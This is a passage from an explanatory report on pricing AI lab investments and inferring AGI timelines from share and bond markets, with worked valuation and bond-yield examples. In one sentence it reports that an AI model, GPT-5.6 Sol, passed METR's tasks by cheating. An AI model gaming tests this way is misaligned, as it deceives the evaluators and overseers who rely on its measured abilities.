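| 8 | $65bn | 9% |
| 15 | $25bn | 24% |
| 24 | $7bn | 86% |

Counting from 2026, four years ends in 2030 and 24 years ends in 2050. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey expects AGI in 2050 if it arrives this century. A price justified by a one-in-twenty chance of AGI in 2030 would therefore require near-certainty if the date were 2050. This supports The Economist's point, at least for a lab whose value depends entirely on a system that advanced.

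The $6 billion is Flapping Airplanes' reported valuation, but the other inputs are illustrative, and each can change the answer a great deal:

- **Price.** At Safe Superintelligence's $32 billion, the eight-year break-even probability is 49%. To bring it back to 9%, a successful Safe Superintelligence would have to be worth about $2.7 trillion.
- **Dilution.** A lab that needs 15 years will probably sell more shares than one that needs four. If today's owners kept only 20% after 15 years, the break-even probability would be 49% instead of 24%. If they kept 20% after 24 years, it would be above 100%, and no forecast could justify the price.
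- **Money back from failure.** Suppose that whenever the lab failed, another company bought it after two years and investors recovered half their money. The eight-year break-even probability would fall from 9% to about 6%. An early sale helps because the investor can put the money to work elsewhere for the other six years.
- **Required return.** The 31% a year that venture firms reported wanting would raise the eight-year figure to 26%, but if that rate already allows for failures, the formula counts them twice.

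### Who gets the gain

The formula gives the chance that *this company* succeeds and its owners collect the value. An investor can't compare that chance directly with a forecast of when somebody will build the system.

Suppose a forecaster gives the capability a 60% chance of arriving within eight years. The $6 billion lab then needs about a 15% chance of being the company that profits if the capability arrives, since 60% × 15% is 9%. A rival might build it first, or several companies might build it within months of each other and compete away the profit. The lab might also finish the system but be unable to sell it safely, the problem that led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra.

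Radical Ventures' count gives a rough sense of the competition. If exactly one of 40 neolabs were going to succeed and all were equally likely to be that one, each would have a 2.5% chance. A lab that needs a 9% chance to justify its valuation would have to be almost four times as likely to succeed as the average. The true odds for an average lab could be higher, because more than one might succeed, or lower, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are looking for the same breakthroughs with far more computing power.

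An investor should ask what would stop competitors from copying a lab's discovery. Patents, secret methods and a head start with customers might protect it. A team's talent is weaker protection, since larger companies can hire its members.

### Using a range of dates

Nobody knows the year, so the investor should replace the single date with a distribution. Suppose the lab, if it succeeds, is equally likely to do so in 4, 8, 15 or 24 years. The average of the four present values in the table is about $53 billion. Dividing $6 billion by $53 billion gives a break-even probability of 11%.

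Averaging the four break-even probabilities gives 31%, and using the average date, just under 13 years away, gives 18%. Both shortcuts give an answer that is too high because they give too little weight to early success, which is worth far more to the investor than late success.

In this example, 85% of the present value comes from the 4-year and 8-year dates, so evidence about the next eight years matters much more than evidence about the 2040s. If the investor ruled out success in four years and treated the other three dates as equally likely, the break-even probability would rise from 11% to 19%.

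The same method works with a forecast that includes a large chance of failure. The investor estimates this lab's chance of success at each date, multiplies each chance by the present value for that date, and adds the results. A 3% chance at each of the four dates, with an 88% chance of never succeeding, would give $6.3 billion, slightly more than the $6 billion price. Cutting each 3% to 2.8% would bring the total below the price and make the lab a bad investment.

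A fuller version would also let the success value and the dilution vary with the date of success. A lab might have the market to itself for a while if it succeeds in 2030, but by 2050 older companies may already serve its customers.

### Paying in stages

Investors can lose less on failures by paying in tranches, instalments that depend on some condition. Suppose an investor agrees to pay $200 million now and another $800 million only if the lab reaches a milestone, which has a 30% chance. The expected outlay is $200 million + 0.3 × $800 million, or $440 million, compared with $1 billion if the investor paid it all upfront.

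The saving is largest when the contract fixes the share price for both payments in advance and a lab must reach the milestone to succeed. The investor then owns the same share of a successful lab as someone who paid the full $1 billion immediately, but has spent much less on unsuccessful ones. For the $6 billion lab with an eight-year wait, the break-even probability falls from 9% to about 4%.

Most of this advantage disappears if the investor has to pay the market price after the milestone. For example, Flapping Airplanes' January investors could put in more money in October, but a share then cost about 3.3 times as much.

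A milestone also has to be informative. If the lab can reach it with a carefully prepared demonstration, the chance of paying the second instalment might be 90% instead of 30%, and the expected outlay rises to $920 million. A milestone that is too strict can also do damage, because a lab making good progress may run out of money for chips just before it would have succeeded. Founders who can raise all the money at once have little reason to accept that risk, which helps explain why investors competing for a famous team may not get staged terms.

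Some investment instalments are scheduled by date alone. In February 2026, SoftBank and Nvidia each planned to invest $30 billion in OpenAI in three instalments over the year, according to a report by The Information cited in Sharma's *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*. Spreading payments like this makes it easier to find the cash, but it protects investors from a failed project only if the contract also lets them stop paying.

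### One lab, two prices

The headline price may differ from the average price investors paid. In April 2026 Cooley, the law firm that advised Ineffable Intelligence, announced the lab's first funding round. *Ineffable Intelligence Announces $1.1 Billion Seed Financing* (2026) gives a post-money valuation of $5.1 billion and calls the round the largest of its kind in Europe. David Silver founded the London lab to build a "superlearner" that discovers knowledge from its own experience, and Etzioni's table lists no product for it.

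Cooley gives a single price for the round, but another lab could announce the same valuation after selling some of its shares at a much lower price. Suppose a lab's investors first paid $11 million at a pre-money valuation of $55 million, then $1.1 billion at a pre-money valuation of $4 billion.

1. The first $11 million raised the lab's value from $55 million to $66 million, so it bought 11/66 of the company, or 16.7%.
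2. The $1.1 billion raised the value from $4 billion to $5.1 billion, so it bought 1.1/5.1, or 21.6%.
3. The second sale diluted the first stake from 16.7% to 13.1%.
4. Together, the investors paid $1.111 billion for 34.6% of the lab. With no other share issues, that implies a blended post-money valuation of about $3.2 billion.

An investor who bought the same proportion of both parts therefore paid 37% less than the headline price. If a success is worth $500 billion and the investor keeps 40% of the original stake, needs a 15% annual return and waits eight years, the break-even probability is 7.8% at $5.1 billion and 4.9% at $3.2 billion. An investor who bought only in the second part paid the full $5.1 billion price, while one who bought only in the first saw the shares rise 61-fold.

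Real start-ups may do something similar. AI Productivity's *AI Startups Are Using Dual-Price Equity to Inflate Unicorn Valuations* summarises a TechCrunch report that some founders sell the same class of shares at two prices, which lets them claim a higher valuation than a single price would support. The article doesn't give the number of companies that do this. A later investor who starts from the last headline valuation should ask for a full list of share sales, with the price and date of each.

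### Amazon's redacted milestone

In late February 2026 Amazon agreed to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, with $15 billion due by the end of March and $35 billion to follow. GeekWire went through the filings. Amazon could buy the remaining shares whenever it wanted, but two events would force it to:

- OpenAI could notify Amazon that it had confidentially filed to list its shares. Amazon would then have at least four weeks to pay.
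- A "Mandatory Funding Event" could occur, in which case Amazon would have to buy all the remaining shares within five business days. The public version of the contract hides what that event is.

The commitment would expire at the end of 2028, or earlier if the two companies terminated a separate, unpublished collaboration agreement.

Two days before the announcement, The Information reported that the $35 billion could depend on OpenAI reaching an AGI milestone or going public. Its sources described terms that the companies were still negotiating, and Reuters could not verify the report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told CNBC, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached."

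GeekWire took the remark as a sign that the hidden milestone was not AGI. The remark supports that reading but doesn't settle the question, because Altman was ruling out deals that stop at AGI, whereas the reported milestone would have made Amazon start paying.

The payments don't reveal the milestone either. Calcbench's *Amazon Offers Glimpse Into AI Investments* (2026) quotes Amazon's accounts for the first quarter, which record the initial $15 billion. Amazon then paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion soon afterwards, according to TMTPost's *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*, which cites the company's filing of 31 July. Darth Sahara's *Amazon полностью закрыла сделку с OpenAI на $50 млрд* (2026) describes this as early payment.

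Under the terms GeekWire describes, the hidden event would have required Amazon to complete its investment within days. The $13.7 billion payment covered only part of the remaining amount, so it was probably voluntary. The $21.3 billion payment could also have been voluntary, or either event could have required it. The completed investment is therefore weak evidence that OpenAI reached AGI.

Amazon also had an ordinary financial reason to pay early. The second payment in the filing was $34,999,999,447.98, because the share price did not divide evenly into $35 billion. This suggests that the companies had fixed the price in February, when OpenAI was valued at $730 billion before the new money. By the autumn the company was reportedly seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, so a right to buy at the February price would have been valuable whether or not OpenAI had come any closer to AGI.

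### The AGI clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft's original contract with OpenAI explicitly depended on AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's rights covered only the technology that came before. OpenAI could therefore end some of its largest obligations by deciding that its own product was AGI.

The companies changed the terms in October 2025, and OpenAI announced that it would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified AGI. Microsoft also kept its rights to OpenAI's internal research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*. Microsoft would face a limit on computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to build AGI itself before anyone had declared it.

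The panel took the final decision away from OpenAI, but OpenAI would still have gained financially from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to a CNBC source cited by Quartz (2026). At the $50 billion of annualised revenue that OpenAI reportedly claimed in October 2026, that share would be about $10 billion a year.

In April 2026 the companies removed this problem by dropping the AGI clause (The Decoder). OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", but the total is now capped, according to Microsoft (2026) and OpenAI's *NEXT PHASE OF MICROSOFT PARTNERSHIP*. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive, and Microsoft has stopped paying OpenAI a share of its own revenue.

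The new terms are much easier to price. An investor in either company can estimate the payments from a sales forecast, an end date and the cap, although the companies did not disclose the cap in their announcements. Under the October terms, the investor also had to guess when a panel would decide that AGI existed.

That guess was nearly impossible to make because the answer depends heavily on the definition of AGI. A panel using Grady and Huang's definition could have verified AGI in January 2026, decades before the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expects it under the institute's definition. A contract can choose one definition, but the parties then have to agree on how to test for it. An AI system can also pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, for example by cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on METR's tasks.

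A smaller milestone is easier to verify. An investor in a lab like Flapping Airplanes could agree to pay the second instalment once the lab matches a named model's test score with a tenth of the training data. The contract would specify who chooses the test questions and keeps them secret, who checks the training data, how much computing power the lab can use, and the deadline. The lab could meet all these terms and still have no customers, so the investor would also need to estimate how often such technical successes lead to a business.

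## Checking forecasts against market prices

An investor who has forecast a capability and valued a company can check the results against market prices. If they disagree, the forecast or the market price may be wrong, or the price may reflect things unrelated to AI. Some economists think government bonds are a better guide than shares in AI companies to transformative AI, meaning AI that would greatly speed up economic growth or threaten human survival.

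### Why AI should affect interest rates

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that expecting AI to cause either an economic boom or human extinction should make people save less. People have little reason to save now if they expect to be ten times richer in 20 years, and no reason if they expect to be dead by then. If enough people saved less, borrowers would have to offer more interest to attract money. Either expectation should therefore raise the long-term real interest rate (the interest rate minus expected inflation).

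The argument rests on a standard formula, which is roughly:

real interest rate = impatience + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth) + yearly extinction risk

Impatience is how strongly people prefer spending now to spending later. Aversion to uneven consumption measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. A value of 1, called logarithmic utility, means that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich. With 1% impatience, logarithmic utility, 2% growth and no extinction risk, the real interest rate is 3%. If everyone knew that growth was about to jump to 30% a year, the rate would be 31%.

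Chow, Halperin and Mazlish compared real interest rates in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with economic growth over the following 10 to 20 years. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth. Their paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) found a similar link using professional forecasts of inflation for 89 countries. But the periods overlap and the countries' economies move together, so there are far fewer independent observations than points on the charts. Interest rates and growth were also both higher a few decades ago, which alone could produce much of the pattern.

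There is almost no direct evidence on how people respond to extinction risk, so researchers have looked at people who learned something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their expected lives. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner, but they don't show that bond yields respond to a risk that everyone shares.

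At the end of 2022, the real interest rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or investors were badly underestimating it. They thought bond prices were especially hard to reconcile with transformative AI arriving in under ten years.

Real yields have probably risen since then. In late 2026 US government bonds paid roughly 5%, so if investors expected inflation of 2.5% a year, the real yield was about 2.5%. The long-run real rate implied by professional forecasters' predictions also rose, from about 1.0% to 1.7%, according to Econbrowser's *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (2026).

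### A 20% chance and a 30-year bond

A bond that makes a single inflation-adjusted payment of $100 in 30 years can illustrate how much a belief about AI should move yields. At the 3% rate from the formula, the bond costs about $40.66 today.

Suppose investors then see a 20% chance that growth will jump to 10% a year after the first ten years. If they were certain of the jump, they would pay only about $8.21 for the bond, because $100 would matter much less to them once they were rich. Since they aren't certain, the price is an average over the two outcomes:

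0.8 × $40.66 + 0.2 × $8.21 = $34.17

That price gives a yield of about 3.6%. Averaging the two yields (3% and 8.3%) instead of the two prices would give 4.1%, which is too high because nearly all of the bond's value comes from the ordinary future, in which people still need the money.

A 20% chance of extinction by year 30 has a similar effect. The bond is then worth nothing in a fifth of cases, so its price falls to $32.53 and its yield rises to about 3.7%. An equally likely, extremely fast boom can't raise the yield further, because the bond's value in that outcome can't fall below zero either. A 20% chance of any AI outcome therefore adds at most about 0.7 percentage points to the 30-year yield.

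| Chance of the outcome | Yield if growth may rise to 10% after year ten | Yield if extinction may come by year 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 5% | 3.1% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 4.7% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 7.2% | 10.7% |

If most investors were nearly sure of transformative AI, it should be obvious from bond yields. If they thought the chance was only 5% or 20%, the effect on yields would be hard to notice. Between March and December 2022, the 30-year real yield in the United States rose from below zero to 1.6%, more than twice the effect of a 20% chance in this example. That rise probably had little to do with AI, since ChatGPT was released only at the end of November and the Federal Reserve was raising interest rates for most of the year to fight inflation.

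The starting point is also uncertain, because nobody can measure the average saver's impatience to within half a percentage point. With a real yield of 2.5%, 2% growth and 0.5% impatience, the formula implies no extinction risk. If impatience is zero instead, the same yield and growth imply a 14% chance of extinction by year 30.

Yields can also fall well below any rate the formula can produce. In autumn 2021 Britain sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of minus 2.4%. The formula gives a positive rate if people are at all impatient and expect any growth, so something else, such as strong demand for safe assets, must have held yields down. Population ageing and government borrowing also affect yields, and central bankers disagree about the direction of some effects. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) report that Stephen Miran argued as a Federal Reserve governor that recent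 fiscal policy, including higher tariffs, was pushing the underlying real rate strongly down.

Shorter bonds give a clearer test of short timelines. A 20% chance of extinction within ten years would add about 2.2 percentage points to the yield on a ten-year bond. The same chance over thirty years would add less to the yield on a thirty-year bond, because the expected loss is spread over three times as long. Bond prices are therefore better evidence against a substantial chance of catastrophe or extreme abundance by 2036 than against the same chance spread over the 2040s and 2050s.

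Even a sizeable chance of AGI may barely raise yields if investors doubt that AGI would transform the economy. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about 40%. If investors agreed but thought AGI had only a 25% chance of raising growth to 10%, the chance of a boom would be 10%. In the 30-year example, that would lift the yield from 3% to only 3.3%. Such doubt is common among experts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts disagreed about AI's economic effects mainly because they had different views of what highly capable AI would do to the economy, not of how soon it would arrive.

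### Bond yields around model releases

Changes in yields may be easier to interpret than their level, because impatience and population ageing don't change much in a month. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) measures how US government bond yields moved around major AI releases by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, xAI and DeepSeek in 2023 and 2024. It leaves out 2025 because of that year's tariff announcements and other policy changes.

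For each of 15 release dates, they compared the yield 15 trading days before the release with the yield 15 trading days after it. Starting before the release allows for leaks, since some outsiders try a model before the public does. On average, yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points, with most of the fall starting about a week before the release.

To test whether chance could explain this, they picked random dates 5,000 times and repeated the calculation. Average changes as extreme as the real one occurred about 3% of the time for ten-year bonds and 2% of the time for 20-year bonds. With a window of only five days on each side, the falls were no longer statistically significant. The movements around releases weren't unusually large, but they were unusually likely to be downward. This surprised the two economists, who had expected large movements in no particular direction.

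By the formula, a falling yield means that investors expect less growth or see a smaller chance of an extreme outcome. Andrews and Farboodi call the extremes "doom" and "bliss". Bond prices don't show which one investors expect, because savings are useless in both. In 2025, Andrews and Farboodi thought that investors took transformative AI seriously, but that the AI releases may have made investors more pessimistic about its effect on growth.

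The longer version of the study, Andrews and Farboodi's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), makes that reading harder to accept. It covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025 and splits them by whether the median Metaculus forecast for general AI moved earlier or later around the release. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier, and didn't change significantly around the other 13.

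If faster progress makes transformative AI more likely, the original theory predicts that yields will rise on news of such progress. The theory could still hold if investors responded to each advance by expecting less growth or a lower chance of doom, but the amounts required are implausible. In the simplest model, for this change alone to explain the fall in yields, the average release must have lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points over 30 releases.

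A yearly chance can't fall by 2.93 points unless it starts at least that high, and a chance of 2.93% a year compounds to about 59% over 30 years. By the formula, it would also have added almost three points to a real yield that was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. News between the releases could have pushed the chance back up each time. Still, Andrews and Farboodi themselves regard the model's assumptions as implausible and discuss several other explanations:

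- AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares. Workers who fear for their income would then save more, and they may buy safe bonds.
- Rich households save more of their income than others do. If AI makes them richer, they have more money to put into bonds.
- Faster growth would help the US government to pay its debts, so investors might accept a lower yield for lending to it. The cost of insuring against an American default didn't change much around the releases, however, which counts against this explanation.

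All three would let yields fall even as investors expected faster growth. A low yield therefore doesn't necessarily mean that investors expect slow progress in AI.

### When open models count

The original study mostly left out open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren 2026, first posted in December 2025) added them. Its sample has 47 models from late 2022 to 2025, 23 open and 24 closed.

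He confirmed that yields fell around closed releases, by 0.13 to 0.18 points on 30-year bonds. The same yields rose by 0.11 to 0.15 points around open releases. When he combined all 47 releases, the total effect was hard to distinguish from zero. The rise around open releases is the weaker finding, because some of his tests couldn't separate it from the general trend in yields, but the difference between open and closed releases held up well.

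If both results are real, investors may care more about who profits from AI than about how capable it becomes. Closed models could concentrate the gains in a few companies, while open models could lead many ordinary firms to borrow for their own AI projects, which would push interest rates up. Björkegren offers the borrowing explanation only as one possibility. He also found no clear difference between releases that brought forecasters' AGI dates forward and those that pushed them back, whereas Andrews and Farboodi found one in their sample of mostly closed models.

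The combined result depends on which releases an economist counts. Andrews and Farboodi got results similar to their main ones when they added Meta and DeepSeek, which both released open models. Björkegren also added Mistral, Alibaba and the open models from Google and OpenAI. Economists have no obvious rule for deciding whether a new model from Mistral is as much news to bond traders as one from OpenAI.

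Both studies also have very little data. In the July 2026 version, each release has a window of 30 trading days on either side, and 30 of these windows fall within about three years, so an average trading day is in at least two of them. The two economists used a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but the regression assumes that each release moves yields in the same way.

Other events around a release date can also move yields. OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and sent investors looking for safety. Dropping any one date barely changes the main pattern, but dropping certain combinations of two or three makes it statistically insignificant. More than half of the releases came in 2025, a year the paper's first version left out because of tariffs. To account for other news, Andrews and Farboodi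 controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of newspaper articles, and found that longer-term yields still fell around good news.

### Could investors be wrong?

Chow and colleagues start from the efficient-market hypothesis, the idea that prices already reflect what investors know. They argue that if bonds were badly mispriced, investors could gain at least $1 trillion in the US government bond market alone, and someone should already have done so. Their critics doubt that anyone could collect the money in time.

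Suppose an investor borrows a 30-year inflation-linked bond, sells it for $100 at a real yield of 2.5%, and plans to buy it back later. If the yield jumps to 3.5% the next day, the bond falls to about $74 and the investor makes $26 before costs. But if other investors don't see transformative AI coming until it arrives, the investor will be dead or too rich to care about $26 by the time the profit comes. The trade is therefore a bet that others will change their minds early enough for the money to be useful.

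But opinions could change years before the technology arrives, as they have about coding agents. Someone who expects AI to cause an economic boom or human extinction can also benefit without waiting for others to change their minds, by borrowing at a low fixed rate for 30 years and spending the money now. The debt would be easy to repay after a boom, and no one would be left to collect it after extinction. If neither happens, the borrower has to repay the loan without the gains from a boom.

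This reply supports the individual believer more than it supports the claim that prices are efficient. A few people can't spend enough to change the world's supply of savings, and lenders limit how much they can borrow. Lower saving would raise yields only if a great many households changed their plans. Long-term yields may therefore reflect the expectations of the average wealthy saver more than the knowledge of the best-informed traders.

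Perhaps traders hadn't thought about AI's future effects. Professional forecasters, at least, were slow to react. According to Econbrowser, American forecasters lowered their outlook for productivity growth to 1.3% in February 2023, in the first survey after ChatGPT's release, and didn't start to raise it for another year.

This excuse is less convincing in 2026, because Federal Reserve officials and large bond investors have debated what AI will do to interest rates. PIMCO's *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* argues that AI may lower real rates over the medium term, even if it eventually raises growth, because people will save more as a precaution and expect the government's finances to improve. PIMCO manages bonds, so it has an interest in telling clients that bonds will do well. But its view shows that an investor can think carefully about AI and still buy long-term bonds. In March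 2026, on the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest rates.

The strongest objection to the original argument is that most people should save more, not less, if they expect to lose their jobs while a small group makes fortunes. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca that models this case. In the model, growth rises from 2% to 11% a year, yet the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares instead of safe bonds rises from 6% to more than 20%.

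Chow and colleagues anticipated the problem in 2023 and replied that rich people have more influence on financial markets, so the winners' desire to spend their future wealth early would largely determine the interest rate. They also thought that growth of 30% a year would have to benefit almost everyone. The first argument fails if the future winners are founders who can't yet borrow against their fortunes, or people who don't know they will win. The second may hold for 30% growth but is less persuasive for 11%.

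An earlier model by the same economist implies the opposite effect. In Maresca (2025), households compete for wealth because it will determine their share of AI's gains, and this competition raises interest rates well before any breakthrough. Both effects are plausible, and nobody has shown which is larger.

Another problem, raised in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), is that economic growth "is not really one thing". In some economic models, growth brings new kinds of goods as well as more of the old ones, which may give people good reason to save. For example, someone who expects to be able to buy an extra 20 healthy years in 2045 might want as much money as possible by then.

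A real bond yield of around 2.5% is hard to reconcile with most savers confidently expecting a widely shared boom or extinction within ten years. It is much weaker evidence against savers seeing a 20% chance of either, or expecting a boom that benefits few people. It is also weak evidence of whether savers are right.

### Why high AI share prices don't settle the date

It is hard to infer from AI share prices when investors expect transformative AI, partly because companies can earn a great deal without building it. Anthropic's existing products, for example, could justify perhaps half of its offer price, depending on how fast their sales grow. Share prices do look like a more direct measure of expectations than bond prices, since someone with a short timeline would probably rather buy AI shares than bet against bonds.

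Faster growth can even lower the total value of shares. Suppose all companies together pay a dividend of $1 that grows as fast as the economy. Under a standard formula, their shares are worth the dividend divided by the gap between the interest rate and the growth rate. With 1% impatience, an aversion of 2 and 2% growth, the interest rate is 5%, so the shares are worth $1 ÷ 0.03, or about $33. If expected growth rises to 3%, the interest rate rises to 7% and the shares fall to $1 ÷ 0.04, or $25, because the higher interest rate outweighs the bigger future dividends. With an aversion below 1, faster growth would raise their value. This calculation ignores risk, and an AI company that takes business from others could gain in either case.

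Extinction risk also lowers share prices, because shareholders would not live to receive dividends. A rise in AI shares could mean that investors expect more from AI or that they fear it less. Chow and colleagues therefore prefer real interest rates, which in their theory move in the same direction for good and bad outcomes. Share prices may also provide little information, since neither the S&P 500 index nor Nvidia's shares moved consistently around the model releases in Andrews and Farboodi's longer study.

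Investors may also buy AI shares as insurance. In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen (2026) models a household that fears a sudden advance in AI will cost it much of its income. The household would like to own part of whatever causes the loss, but founders and early investors hold most of it privately, so listed AI shares are the best protection it can buy. A programmer who worries about being replaced by AI might hold Anthropic shares, hoping they will rise if the job disappears.

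In the paper's main example, the advance raises the economy's total consumption by 50% but halves the household's share of it, so the household consumes 25% less. An extra dollar is then worth about 3.2 times as much to the household as before. AI companies' dividends rise 3.2-fold, while other companies' dividends rise by 20%. The household will therefore pay more for each dollar of AI companies' current dividends, even if it expects to lose money on the shares in most years.

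| Yearly chance of the advance | Price per dollar of AI dividends | Price per dollar of other dividends |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $10.40 | $9.80 |
| 0.5% | $15.50 | $11.10 |
| 1% | $26.50 | $13.30 |

These figures assume no risk of extinction. If one advance in five killed everyone, the AI price in the last row would fall to $20.50 and the other price to $12, because a policy that pays out after extinction is worthless.

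AI agents wrote the paper, except for a preface and most of an appendix. In the preface, Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, warns that the agents made minor mathematical errors. He also says that one proposition, about households blocking AI development, is wrong as written. The share-price result is separate from that proposition, but it depends on invented inputs, such as the 25% loss. The paper doesn't estimate how much of the real price of AI shares comes from investors buying them as insurance.

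The example shows that a high price can badly mislead someone trying to predict when the advance will happen. Investors pay twice as much for AI dividends as for others when the advance has a 1% chance of happening each year. At that rate, it would take about 69 years before the advance was more likely than not to have happened.
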